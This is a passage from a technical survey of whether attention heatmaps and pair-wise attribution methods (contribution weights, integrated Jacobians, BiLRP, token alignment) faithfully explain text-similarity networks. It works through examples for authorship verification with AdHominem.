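| Distance between the two averages | 0.22 | 1.32 |
| Conicity | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The two heatmaps would look completely different from each other in either case, but the sentence vector moves six times as far when the hidden states are diverse.

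*Conicity*, in the last row, is the average cosine between the hidden states and their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(h_j, \bar h)$$

A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Mohankumar and colleagues found an average conicity between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, depending on the data set. Vectors with random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

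The conicity of random vectors depends mainly on text length. In a high-dimensional space, each of $n$ random vectors has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their mean. This gives 0.23 for a 19-token sentence and 0.02 for a hospital record of 1,858 tokens, compared with published values of 0.25 and 0.02 for those two data sets. A conicity of 0.5 is therefore more remarkable in a long text than in a short one, so conicity in AdHominem should be measured separately for the words of a sentence and the sentences of a review.

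Mohankumar and colleagues describe the hidden states as lying in a narrow cone. This description fits a conicity of 0.77 (an angle of about 40 degrees) better than one of 0.43 (about 65 degrees).

High conicity also doesn't guarantee that the weights are unimportant. Split every hidden state into a part $m$ that all positions share and a remainder $r_j$. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_j \alpha_j h_j = m + \sum_j \alpha_j r_j$$

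The part that all the hidden states share reaches the average unchanged, whatever the weights are. Adding (10, 0) to each of the diverse hidden states would raise their conicity from 0.12 to over 0.99, yet moving the weight from "cuz" to "works" would still shift the average by 1.32. The weights matter only if the remainders are large enough to affect the output, and conicity does not measure that.

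The published results fit this caution. The network that sorted newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball had a conicity of 0.77, and its attention weights had a correlation of 0.72 with gradients. On questions that require two facts, conicity was lower, at 0.48, but so was the correlation, at 0.16. If similar hidden states were the main cause of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients, the newsgroup network should have had the lower correlation.

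### Training for diverse hidden states

Changing the conicity of a network is a better test than comparing tasks. Mohankumar and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{conicity}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for most data sets and lower for two, and called the resulting model the Diversity LSTM. A stricter version, the Orthogonal LSTM, subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones.

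| Data set | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, diversity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Accuracy, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| Diabetes records | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Quora question pairs | 0.59 | 0.04 | 78.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% |
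| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1% | 58.2% | 37.4% |

The penalty usually lowered accuracy by about a point or less, although it lowered it by almost five points on the CNN questions. On Amazon reviews and diabetes records, the Diversity LSTM still performed far better than the network without context, so it was still using the surrounding words. The Quora result can't show this because context hardly helped there.

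Attention weights affected the output more in the modified networks than in the originals. When Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the weights, the predictions changed considerably. When they erased hidden states in order of attention weight, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures.

These two results follow almost directly from the penalty, since an average of diverse vectors is more sensitive to its weights. They don't show that a weight reflects the importance of the word printed under it. If an encoder's hidden state at each position described only the previous word, the hidden states could be perfectly diverse and shuffling the weights would ruin the predictions, but every heatmap would be off by one word.

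Comparisons with the words themselves are more informative. Attention's correlation with gradients rose on 13 of 14 data sets, for example from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, and fell only on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51. These are Pearson correlations, not Kendall's tau.

They also trained a separate network to pick out a small set of words from which the classifier could still make its prediction, and added up the attention on those words. On IMDB, the words' share of attention rose from 47% with the ordinary LSTM to 76% with the Diversity LSTM, although the sets became shorter. On Amazon, it rose from 35% to 40%, but the sets grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so enrichment (the share of attention divided by the share of text) fell from 2.1 to 1.7. Enrichment rose on six of the eight classification data sets and fell on Amazon and, very slightly, on anemia records. The Amazon result is a reason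 for caution with AdHominem, which also works on Amazon reviews.

On the Quora question pairs, attention in the ordinary LSTM had a correlation of only 0.19 with gradients, and the penalty raised it to 0.58. With integrated gradients, the correlation rose from −0.06 to 0.21. The standard deviations were all above 0.3, so many individual pairs still had weak correlations. Decisions also took longer to flip than in other tasks. Mohankumar and colleagues explain that a network has to use the whole sentence to recognise a paraphrase. If so, a few heavily weighted words cannot account for such a decision, however diverse the hidden states are, and the same may be true of decisions about an author's style.

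Their Quora network was not Siamese, because it used the last hidden state of one question to set the weights in the other. Adding the penalty to AdHominem would be easy, but its effect there is unknown.

### The size and direction of the vector

A position with a high weight may still contribute little if its vector is short or points in a direction that the rest of the network ignores. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* works this out for a transformer with a single attention layer and a linear output. For one attention head, let $z_t$ be the number that word $t$'s vector contributes to the output at full weight. The head's output is then $\bar z = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t$, and its gradient with respect to the word's input vector $e_t$ has the form

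$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \big( a + (z_t - \bar z)\, b \big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors that are the same for every word in the text. The first term reflects how changing the word would change the vector that the attention weight multiplies. The second reflects how it would change the weight itself, which matters most when the word's $z_t$ is far from the average. The gradient is proportional to $\alpha_t$ but also depends on $z_t$, so attention and gradients can be correlated without agreeing.

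The paper gives a similar formula for LIME, which works by removing random sets of words. In long texts with no repeated words, the score of word $t$ is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,(\alpha_t z_t - \alpha'_t z'_t)$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $z'_t$ are the corresponding values for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. If $z_t$ is zero, the word's own term disappears however high its attention weight is. An invented example shows the difference.

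| Word | Attention weight | $z$ | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |

Word A is by far the darkest in the heatmap, but it adds nothing to the output of 0.2. It does lower the output by diluting the contributions of the other two words. If A were missing and their weights grew to fill the gap, the output would be 0.5. A heatmap does not show whether a dark word contributes evidence or only dilutes the other words.

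LIME's formula leaves out this effect because its proof assumes that every word's weight becomes small as the text gets longer. The formula is therefore least reliable for a word that holds most of the attention, the case that matters most to someone reading a heatmap. The analysis also covers only one layer, without the nonlinear steps of a full transformer.

The heatmap also can't show that B and C push the output in opposite directions, since both have positive weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a review that calls a film great and then regrets that it isn't available on home video. The words with the highest weights were "great", "too" and "bad", although "great" and "bad" suggest opposite ratings.

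### Repeated evidence

Attention and influence sometimes disagree because the usual leave-one-out tests of influence miss repeated evidence. Suppose a review contains five misspellings of the same kind, each with an attention weight of 0.15 and a similar hidden state. Together they make up 75% of the weighted average of hidden states. Deleting one and rescaling the other weights leaves 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, so the output barely changes. The same is true of each of the others, so leave-one-out would rate all five as unimportant. If the review had a single misspelling with a weight of 0.75, deleting it would remove the evidence entirely.

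The attention weights describe this spelling habit better than leave-one-out does, because they add up to its true share of the average. A low correlation between the weights and the leave-one-out scores would then be evidence against leave-one-out. Correcting all the misspellings of one kind together and recording the change in distance measures their joint effect. Methods that remove many combinations of words, such as KernelSHAP, also capture some of this effect.

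### One text or two

Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text acts only as a gate, because each word's score depends only on its own hidden state and fixed parameters. They say this argument does not apply to tasks with two texts, because the second text helps set the weights.

They supported this by replacing the learned weights either before training, so that the network could adapt, or after it. The first two rows of the table come from the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, on which AdHominem's two tiers are modelled. The other columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

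| Data set | Accuracy, learned weights | Uniform weights, retrained | Uniform weights, after training | Shuffled weights, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (one text) | 89.7% | +0.2 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| Yelp (one text) | 65.8% | −0.7 | −8.0 | −10.7 |
| SNLI (two texts) | 75.7% | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (two texts) | 61.1% | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN (two texts) | 63.4% | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |

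The design of the networks explains much of this very large difference. In the two-text networks, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first text, and the second text affects the output only by setting the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove the second text's influence, so the network must classify the relation between two sentences using only one of them. On SNLI and MultiNLI, which have three classes each, accuracy fell to about 34%, roughly chance.

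These results show that information about the second text passed through the attention weights, but not that the highlighted words were the ones that mattered. A fairer comparison would give the classifier a summary of the second text directly and then make the weights uniform.

Vashishth and colleagues do not mention Siamese networks, but their argument applies to AdHominem because the network computes the attention weights for each review from that review alone. With uniform weights, a Siamese network would still represent both texts in its feature vectors, so there is no reason to expect its accuracy to collapse as accuracy did in the SNLI experiments.

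A gate may still explain something. If it is open for one word and nearly closed for the rest, its setting gives some information about what reached the output. A two-text network is also a gate for any fixed partner text, because the extra term in its formula is then a constant that could be absorbed into the parameter $b$. The gate's setting changes with the partner, so the network's weights are specific to the comparison, unlike AdHominem's. They are still subject to contextual mixing and the other problems described above.

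The one-text rows also contain evidence in favour of attention. Shuffling the trained hierarchical network's weights lowered its Yelp score by 10.7 points, although retraining it with uniform weights barely lowered the score. The trained network therefore depended on its learned weights, even though a network trained without them could perform almost as well. The same may well be true of AdHominem.

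Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, annotators judged them relevant in 84% of the film reviews and 98.5% of the two-text examples, which were short stories with questions. With shuffled weights, the network still classified 84% of the film reviews correctly but answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The film-review weights therefore looked plausible to annotators even though the network could classify most reviews correctly without them.

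### Many layers and many heads

Most systems for comparing texts are now built on transformers, which have the same problems in a more complicated form. Different ways of combining the weights from all the heads and layers into one number per word can produce different rankings. Suppose two heads weight three words as follows:

| Word | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
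| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Word B ranks first by the average and last by the maximum.

Mixing also accumulates from layer to layer. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of research on how transformers process text, describes attention weights as increasingly diffuse in deeper layers, where it becomes hard to trace a prediction back to particular words. It also reports that networks trained to fill in masked words, such as BERT, partly lose the identity of each word in the early layers and reconstruct it in the last ones. A heatmap from a middle layer may therefore highlight positions whose vectors contain little information about the words there.

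*Attention rollout*, one of the corrections Mondal and Jagtap describe, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. Suppose the last layer gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 and position 2 a weight of 0.1. In the layer below, position 1 gets half its content from each of two words, and position 2 gets 20% from word 1 and 80% from word 2. Word 1's share is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47, even though position 1 has a weight of 0.9 in the last layer. The table for "cuz it works" uses the same calculation.

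Rollout corrects for mixing only if the vectors mix in proportion to the attention weights, and it ignores their size and direction. A related method, *attention flow*, treats the layers as a network of pipes and finds the paths that can carry the most from each word to the output. According to Mondal and Jagtap, both methods track a word's effect on predictions better than raw attention does. But Mihaila found that rollout matched human highlights much worse than raw attention on film reviews, with an F1 score of 0.133 against 0.327. On the other two tasks, rollout and raw attention did about equally well.

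Changing the attention weights inside a transformer has larger effects than changing them in AdHominem. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, accuracy dropped substantially even on single texts. Each layer's weights help build the hidden states for the next layer, so shuffling them damages those representations and not just the final summary. The result shows that BERT depends on its attention layers, but it doesn't make a heatmap of the weights easier to interpret.

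### Attention sinks and contribution weights

Many language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such tokens *attention sinks*. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) found that the first token received an average of 70.8% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B. A heatmap of the raw weights would mostly highlight the first token in every text.

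The simplest correction multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In Llama, this reduces the first token's average from 0.708 to 0.159. The published table gives the same three figures for a smaller Llama model, so one of the rows may be a copying error. Cunningham and Cirone object that this correction still ignores direction, and a long vector may cancel others instead of reinforcing them. Another method measures the distance between each vector and the layer's output, but it can't distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from those that oppose it.

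Their own measure, the *contribution weight*, takes direction into account. If $v_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ is the output of the attention layer, then

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot \alpha_j v_j}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

Contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but can be negative. In Llama, the first token's average contribution weight is 0.142, a fifth of its attention weight.

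The table applies the formula to the earlier two-dimensional example.

| Word | Attention weight | Contribution, diverse hidden states | Contribution, similar hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuz | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| it | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| works | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.10 |

When the hidden states are diverse, the measure shows that the contribution of "works" opposes that of the rest of the sentence. When they are similar, it only reproduces the attention weights, even though moving most of the weight to "works" would hardly change the average. The correction accounts for the size and direction of the vectors but not for whether they are interchangeable. It also doesn't account for contextual mixing, because it credits each position with its whole vector.

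Cunningham and Cirone tested four language models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) on mathematical word problems and educational web pages. They scored each token by its average contribution to later positions and compared four scores: raw attention, two versions that include vector length, and contribution weights. They set the vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse each model became at predicting the text.

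On the word problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. Removing the tokens they ranked highest did the most damage, and removing those they ranked lowest did the least. Raw attention did worst. Results on the web pages were much the same, with a partial exception for DeepSeek when the top tokens were removed. Llama also kept its accuracy on reading and reasoning tasks at higher removal rates when tokens were removed based on contribution weights. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

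The test favors the new measure, because setting a vector to zero removes exactly the quantity that contribution weights are calculated from. Removing the words from the text would have been a more independent check.

Cunningham and Cirone also protected the sinks from removal in their main tests, on the grounds that sinks carry no meaning. When they lifted this protection, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse at once. This would count as a success for raw attention under the rule that removing important tokens should do the most damage, but they count it as a failure because the tokens are "semantically void". In a separate experiment, however, predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the first token's vector, and they conclude that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens. Sinks therefore influence the output, even though they are useless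 to a linguist as an explanation.

For tokens other than the first, attention alone accounted for 45% of the variance in contribution weights, attention multiplied by vector length for 58%, and attention multiplied by the cosine for 83%. Direction therefore mattered more than length in these models, and a heatmap shows neither.

All four models predict the next word rather than compare two texts. But the formula applies to any weighted average, so computing contribution weights for AdHominem at both tiers would take little work. The formula also gives scores for Kirby's best authorship network, which averages ModernBERT's final hidden states with equal weights. Positions whose vectors are longer or closer in direction to the average get higher contribution weights, even though their summary weights are identical. But ModernBERT's many layers mix information between positions, so these scores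 would describe positions much better than words.

### Combining attention with gradients or human judgments

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight in BERT by its gradient, which measures how fast the score for the predicted class would rise if that weight increased. They set negative gradients to zero and average the products over all layers and heads. If later layers make little use of a weight, its gradient is near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the average.

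They then turn these products into word scores with *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that divides a total among players according to how much each adds to every possible group of the others. In the most successful version, which uses only the attention from BERT's classification position, the total is a sum. A given word therefore adds the same amount to any group it joins, so the Shapley values are the original products on another scale.

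That version did about as well as SHAP in tests that masked the highest-scoring words in film reviews and news articles. It needed only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SHAP needs many passes. Scores from attention without gradients did notably worse. The comparison did not include gradients without attention, so it doesn't show how much the attention weights added. Because the method discards negative gradients, it can't identify words that counted against the prediction. For a Siamese network, one could take the gradient of the distance instead of a class score, and the word scores would depend on the partner text.

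By contrast, Mihaila trained a small network, ExpNet, to predict human highlights from BERT's attention. For each word, ExpNet receives 24 numbers, which are the attention to and from the classification position in each of the last layer's 12 heads. Mihaila trained it on two of the three tasks at a time and tested it on the third.

| Task | Raw attention | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.327 | 0.398 |
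| Grammatical errors | 0.353 | 0.468 |
| Hate speech | 0.362 | 0.473 |

The F1 scores show that BERT's attention contains more information about the words people would choose than a plain average reveals. For hate speech, attention from the words to the classification position alone gave an F1 score of 0.503, higher than the full version. Most heatmaps show attention from the classification position to the words instead.

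ExpNet's training rewards agreement with people and never checks what BERT's prediction depends on, so its scores are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

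## Explaining a comparison by pairs of words

Attention weights are a by-product of how a network averages its hidden states, whereas attribution methods were designed to score words by their effect on the output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova found no good reason to use attention for faithful word scores. Attention weights reflect a single point in the computation, while attribution methods typically follow the whole path from the word embeddings to the output. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

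They have in mind a developer who wants to know which words a prediction depended on, whether or not the answer looks sensible. They accept that attention may have other uses, and cite a study in which attention trained with supervision helped people finish a task faster. An expert witness needs a faithful explanation at least as much as a developer does, so their argument also applies to AdHominem's heatmaps.

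The attribution methods that Bastings and Filippova prefer also have faults. They often disagree with one another, and Bastings and Filippova concede that some have proved unreliable. The gradient for a decisive word can be close to zero when the network's output has levelled off. More fundamentally, a list of word scores doesn't show how words depend on each other, which is much of what a reader wants to know when a network compares two texts.

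### Splitting a similarity score into pairs

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, that scores for single words are not enough, because a word's effect on a comparison depends on the other text. Similarity models typically multiply the vectors of the two texts, so scores should be assigned to pairs of words, one from each text.

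The simplest case is a network that adds up word vectors and compares the sums by their dot product. If $u_i$ are the word vectors of one text and $v_j$ those of the other, then

$$y_1 \cdot y_2 = \Big(\sum_i u_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_j v_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j u_i \cdot v_j$$

Every term on the right belongs to exactly one pair of words. In an invented example, one text consists of "cuz" (2, 1) and "microwave" (1, −1), and the other consists of "cuz" (2, 1) and "novel" (−1, 1).

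| | cuz | novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuz | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| microwave | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The text vectors are (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their dot product is 3, the sum of the four pair scores. The shared "cuz" raises the similarity by 5, and the different topics lower it by 2. The totals in the last column are scores for single words of the first text. They show that "cuz" favoured a match, but not which word of the second text it matched.

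In a network with attention, each $u_i$ is a hidden state multiplied by its weight, $\alpha_i h_i$. If the other text has weights $\beta_j$ and hidden states $k_j$, the score of a pair is $\alpha_i \beta_j (h_i \cdot k_j)$. The attention weights scale this score, but the dot product of the hidden states determines its sign and may be zero. Two words can therefore both be dark red in their heatmaps but contribute nothing as a pair. Since each text's weights are computed without the other text, only the dot product can indicate whether two words match.

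### What a Euclidean distance changes

AdHominem measures a distance, and a distance also depends on pairs of words within the same text:

$$d^2 = \lVert y_1 - y_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert y_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert y_2 \rVert^2 - 2\, y_1 \cdot y_2$$

In the example, $d^2$ is 9 + 5 − 2 × 3, or 8. The 9 comes from pairs of words within the first text and the 5 from pairs within the second. Only the last term, −2 × 3, comes from pairs with one word in each text. The distance, 2.83, doesn't split into a sum because of the square root, but the squared distance is enough to explain the decision, because a distance below 2 is the same as a squared distance below 4.

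The part that compares the texts also depends on the vector space's zero point. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of both text vectors leaves their distance unchanged but can raise their dot product from 3 to 143. Pair scores for a distance therefore mean little without a chosen zero point, such as the vector of a blank text.

Comparing four versions of the texts avoids this choice. The table shows how the squared distance in the example changes when "cuz" is missing from one text or both.

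| Texts that contain "cuz" | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8 |
| First only | 17 |
| Second only | 9 |
| Both | 8 |

Adding "cuz" to only the first text raises the squared distance by 9, and adding it to only the second raises it by 1. If these effects were independent, adding it to both would raise the squared distance from 8 to 18. It actually stays at 8, so the match accounts for −10, which is −2 times the pair score of 5. The parts that depend on only one text cancel out in this calculation, regardless of where the zero point is.

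This test needs no attribution method and would work on AdHominem as it is. For the pair of reviews about a microwave and a leg brace, one would measure the distance between the unchanged reviews, then again with "&" replaced by "and" in the first review, in the second, and in both, and square the four distances. If the ampersand mattered because both reviews contain it, replacing it in only one should increase the distance much more than replacing it in both. Testing every pair of words this way would take far too long, but the test is a good check on the few pairs that an expert wants to mention.

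### Integrated Jacobians

The exact split requires text vectors that are sums of word vectors, which an LSTM or a transformer does not produce. For example, an encoder might add the numbers for the words in a text and square the sum. If a text has two words with the numbers 1 and 2, its value is 9, of which 1 comes from the first word alone, 4 from the second alone, and 4 from their combination. Any method that assigns scores to individual words has to divide that last 4 between them.

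Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) solved this problem in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* by extending integrated gradients to two inputs. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a *reference input* that stands for an uninformative text. They used a row of padding tokens as long as the text itself.
2. Move from the reference to the text in $N$ equal steps, by blending their input vectors. At each step, compute the Jacobian, a table of how fast each coordinate of the text vector changes with each coordinate of the input.
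3. Average these tables to get the *integrated Jacobian*, and multiply it by the difference between the input and the reference. This gives each word a vector $u_i$.
4. Do the same for the other text, and take the dot product of every $u_i$ with every $v_j$.

In symbols, if $e$ is the encoder, $x_i$ the input vector of word $i$, and $r_i$ the reference vector at the same position, then

$$u_i = \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\big(r + t(x - r)\big)\, dt\right](x_i - r_i), \qquad \sum_i u_i = e(x) - e(r)$$

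The average over $N$ steps approximates the integral. The second equation shows that the method rewrites the output of a nonlinear encoder as a sum of word vectors, so the comparison can again be split into pairs of words.

In the squaring example, with 0 as the reference, the rate of change rises steadily from 0 to 6 and averages 3. The words 1 and 2 therefore get scores of 3 and 6, which add up to 9. If the other text has the words 1 and 1 and the value 4, its rate of change averages 2, so each word gets 2. Multiplying each word score in the first text by each in the second gives pair scores of 6, 6, 12 and 12, which add up to 36, the product of 9 and 4. Gradients taken only at the end of the path would have given the words of the first text 6 and 12, which add up to 18, twice the text's value.

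For a general similarity function $f$, the pair scores add up to

$$f(a, b) - f(a, r_b) - f(r_a, b) + f(r_a, r_b)$$

This is the same calculation as the one with four versions of "cuz", except that it blanks out whole texts. To make the sum equal the similarity score, Möller and colleagues subtracted the reference's vector from every text vector, so that any comparison with the reference scores zero. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because a vector of zeros has no direction.

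These changes alter the scores, so the network needs further training. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the rank correlation between the best network's scores and human judgments fell from 0.876 to 0.859. For a RoBERTa network with no earlier training on sentence comparison, the correlation fell from 0.861 to 0.777. The exact explanation describes the adapted network, which would be a problem in court if a different network had made the decision. An approximate version of the method works on existing networks.

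AdHominem might avoid the retraining if both texts used the same reference vector, because subtracting the same vector from both doesn't change the distance between them. The explanation would also have to include the pairs of words within each text.

Möller and colleagues call their scores provably correct and therefore faithful. The proof guarantees that the scores add up to the right total, but so would assigning all 36 to one pair in the squaring example. The formal properties of integrated gradients rule out such an arbitrary split, but a different reference input could still give different scores. Möller and colleagues also note that the scores show which pairs are relevant to a prediction but not why.

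### Cost and findings

The number of steps needed depends on the network and on which layer the explanation goes back to. For their best network, the pair scores for the ninth layer differed from the total by only about 0.005 after 50 steps. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps to reach an error of about 0.002, and the errors for the earliest layers had not begun to converge after 2,500. In the RoBERTa network, the error for the input words was about 0.01 after 2,500 steps.

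Stopping at the ninth layer saves computation but reintroduces contextual mixing. Each position at that layer already contains information from other words, so a score for two positions is not strictly a score for two words.

Möller and colleagues scored word pairs in 1,000 sentence pairs. In one late layer, 38% of the scores were negative, so mismatches counted against similarity, as when "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. When they explained only the final vectors, about 95% of the scores were positive, and the negative effect of "poorly" disappeared. The highest-scoring pairs were mainly nouns and verbs.

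On average, the top 5% of word pairs added up to 77% of the similarity score, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. In many comparisons, the top pairs added up to far more than the whole score, or to a negative number, and the remaining pairs made up the difference. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5%. An expert who showed a court the ten strongest pairs would often leave out most of the calculation.

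### Layer-wise relevance propagation for pairs

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for dot products. BiLRP starts with the similarity score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among pairs of neurons in each layer until it reaches pairs of input features.

BiLRP can process each text separately. For every coordinate of the text vector, ordinary relevance propagation divides the coordinate's value among the words. This gives each word a vector of shares, and the score of a pair of words is the dot product of their vectors. Integrated Jacobians also end with this dot product but obtain the word vectors differently.

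In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted BiLRP to transformers and tested it on a task with a known answer. They trained a BERT network to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the pairs that should matter were the matching nouns. The average cosine similarity between the BiLRP scores and these pairs was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a simple comparison of token embeddings and 0.62 for a method based on second derivatives.

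This test gives better evidence than most tests of explanations because it checks the pairs themselves, but it still assumes that the network solved the task by matching nouns. The network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so it had learned the task well but not perfectly. Some of the gap between 0.81 and 1 may therefore come from the network rather than from BiLRP.

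Their test on ordinary sentences provides less evidence about pairs. They added up each word's scores over the whole partner sentence, fed the network the highest-scoring words first, and measured how quickly the resulting vector approached the full sentence's vector. BiLRP did better than the other methods on every network and data set tested. But the test evaluates a ranking of single words, so a method could pass it while matching those words with the wrong partners.

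Vasileiou and Eberle also found matches that a linguist would not have chosen. In a BERT network that averages its hidden states, the strongest type of pair was between the markers that BERT places at the end of each sentence. In biomedical texts, two of the three networks based high similarity mainly on repeated words such as "leukemia". An authorship network that relied on repetitions of "microwave" in the same way would be matching topics, and a table of pairs would show this more directly than two separate heatmaps.

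A network with 768 coordinates per text vector needs 768 backward passes for each sentence. This took about two minutes per sentence pair on the graphics card used. The results for a text can be stored and reused in comparisons with other texts, which would help an expert who compares one disputed letter with many known ones.

### Token alignment

Other systems build word pairs into the similarity score itself. ColBERT, a search system, keeps a vector for every token. For each query token, it finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up the similarities of these pairs. BERTScore, a metric for evaluating translations, matches tokens in both directions and combines the results.

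The reader can see which matches make up the score. However, Opitz and colleagues warn in their survey that an alignment of token vectors is not an alignment of input words, because the vectors also carry context. Every token also has a best match, even if that match is poor. In the example with "cuz", the best match for "microwave" is "cuz", with a score of 1, because "novel" is worse.

Alignment can also make the output of an attribution method easier to read. Opitz, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Similar, but why?*, present XPLAINSIM, a toolkit that computes pair scores for existing networks with the method of Möller and colleagues. They found the raw tables of scores rather flat, so they added two ways to reduce them to a list of links. MaxAlign links two words only if each is the other's best match. FlowAlign distributes the weight of all the words in one text over the words of the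 other, choosing the overall distribution that most favours high-scoring pairs, and keeps the pairs that carry enough weight.

They tested both on English sentences and their translations into ten languages, in which people had marked the corresponding words. The table shows three of the five networks. XLM-R is a general language network, while the other two were trained to compare texts.

| Network | MaxAlign, precision | MaxAlign, recall | MaxAlign, F1 | FlowAlign, F1 |
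|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.527 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.494 |
| M-MPNet | 0.797 | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.606 |
| M-E5-Base | 0.775 | 0.477 | 0.591 | 0.638 |

Linking words by their position in the sentence gave an F1 score of 0.253. FlowAlign did much better for all five networks, so the pair scores contain information about translation. But the test measures plausibility, meaning agreement with people. The large differences between MaxAlign and FlowAlign also show that the links depend on how one simplifies the table. After simplification, the links no longer add up to the similarity score, and negative scores are no longer visible.

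In another experiment, Opitz and colleagues used the toolkit to examine a search network. They added up the scores of each word in a passage and found that 97.6% of the totals for stop words, such as "the" and "of", were within 0.05 of zero. The totals for other words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. A search engine can safely ignore stop words, but habits in using them are a classic sign of authorship. Repeating the experiment on an authorship network would show whether it uses stop words.

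Long texts are an obstacle for authorship verification. The toolkit's developers say that the attribution method requires too much computation for long texts without further changes. Two AdHominem reviews of average length also have 79,524 word pairs (282 × 282), far too many to read. The pair scores can be summed by category without changing the total. A small table could then show how much of the score came from misspellings matched with misspellings, punctuation with punctuation, and topic nouns with topic nouns. Linguists would have to label the categories before seeing the scores, as in the blind test of heatmaps.

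### Style features and written explanations

Many features of style, such as a preference for short sentences, do not belong to any pair of words, so some methods explain similarity by named features instead. The survey by Opitz and colleagues describes S3BERT, which reserves separate groups of coordinates for aspects of meaning such as negation or quantity, and another group for whatever those aspects don't cover. The overall similarity of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" is 0.76, raised by the shared concepts and lowered by the different numbers.

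XPLAINSIM lets users define their own aspects by supplying a similarity measure for each. For authorship, these could be spelling, punctuation, sentence length and topic. The score would then split exactly into a part for each aspect, with almost no extra computation once the network is trained. However, a group of coordinates labelled "punctuation" may also encode topic. To check this, one could change only the punctuation in a set of texts and see whether only the punctuation part of the score changes.

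In another approach, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about each text, and the answers become the text's coordinates. According to the survey, these systems beat some simple baselines but do not yet seem to match ordinary text vectors, probably because it is hard to find questions that work for all texts.

Authorship researchers have also used written explanations. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* has a language model describe the style of representative points in a network's vector space. Its faithfulness test compares predictions from this described space with the network's own. Agreement shows that the descriptions preserve useful information, but not that both sets of predictions were reached for the same reasons.

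CAVE divides its written explanation into findings about separate linguistic features, so a reader can check whether they are consistent with the verdict. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because a system that first chose a verdict and then wrote reasons for it would easily pass. For the misplaced quotation marks, a better test would be to correct "it"s" to "it's" in one document and see whether the system still concluded that the same person wrote both documents. If it did, with no loss of confidence, the quotation marks were probably not an important reason for the verdict.

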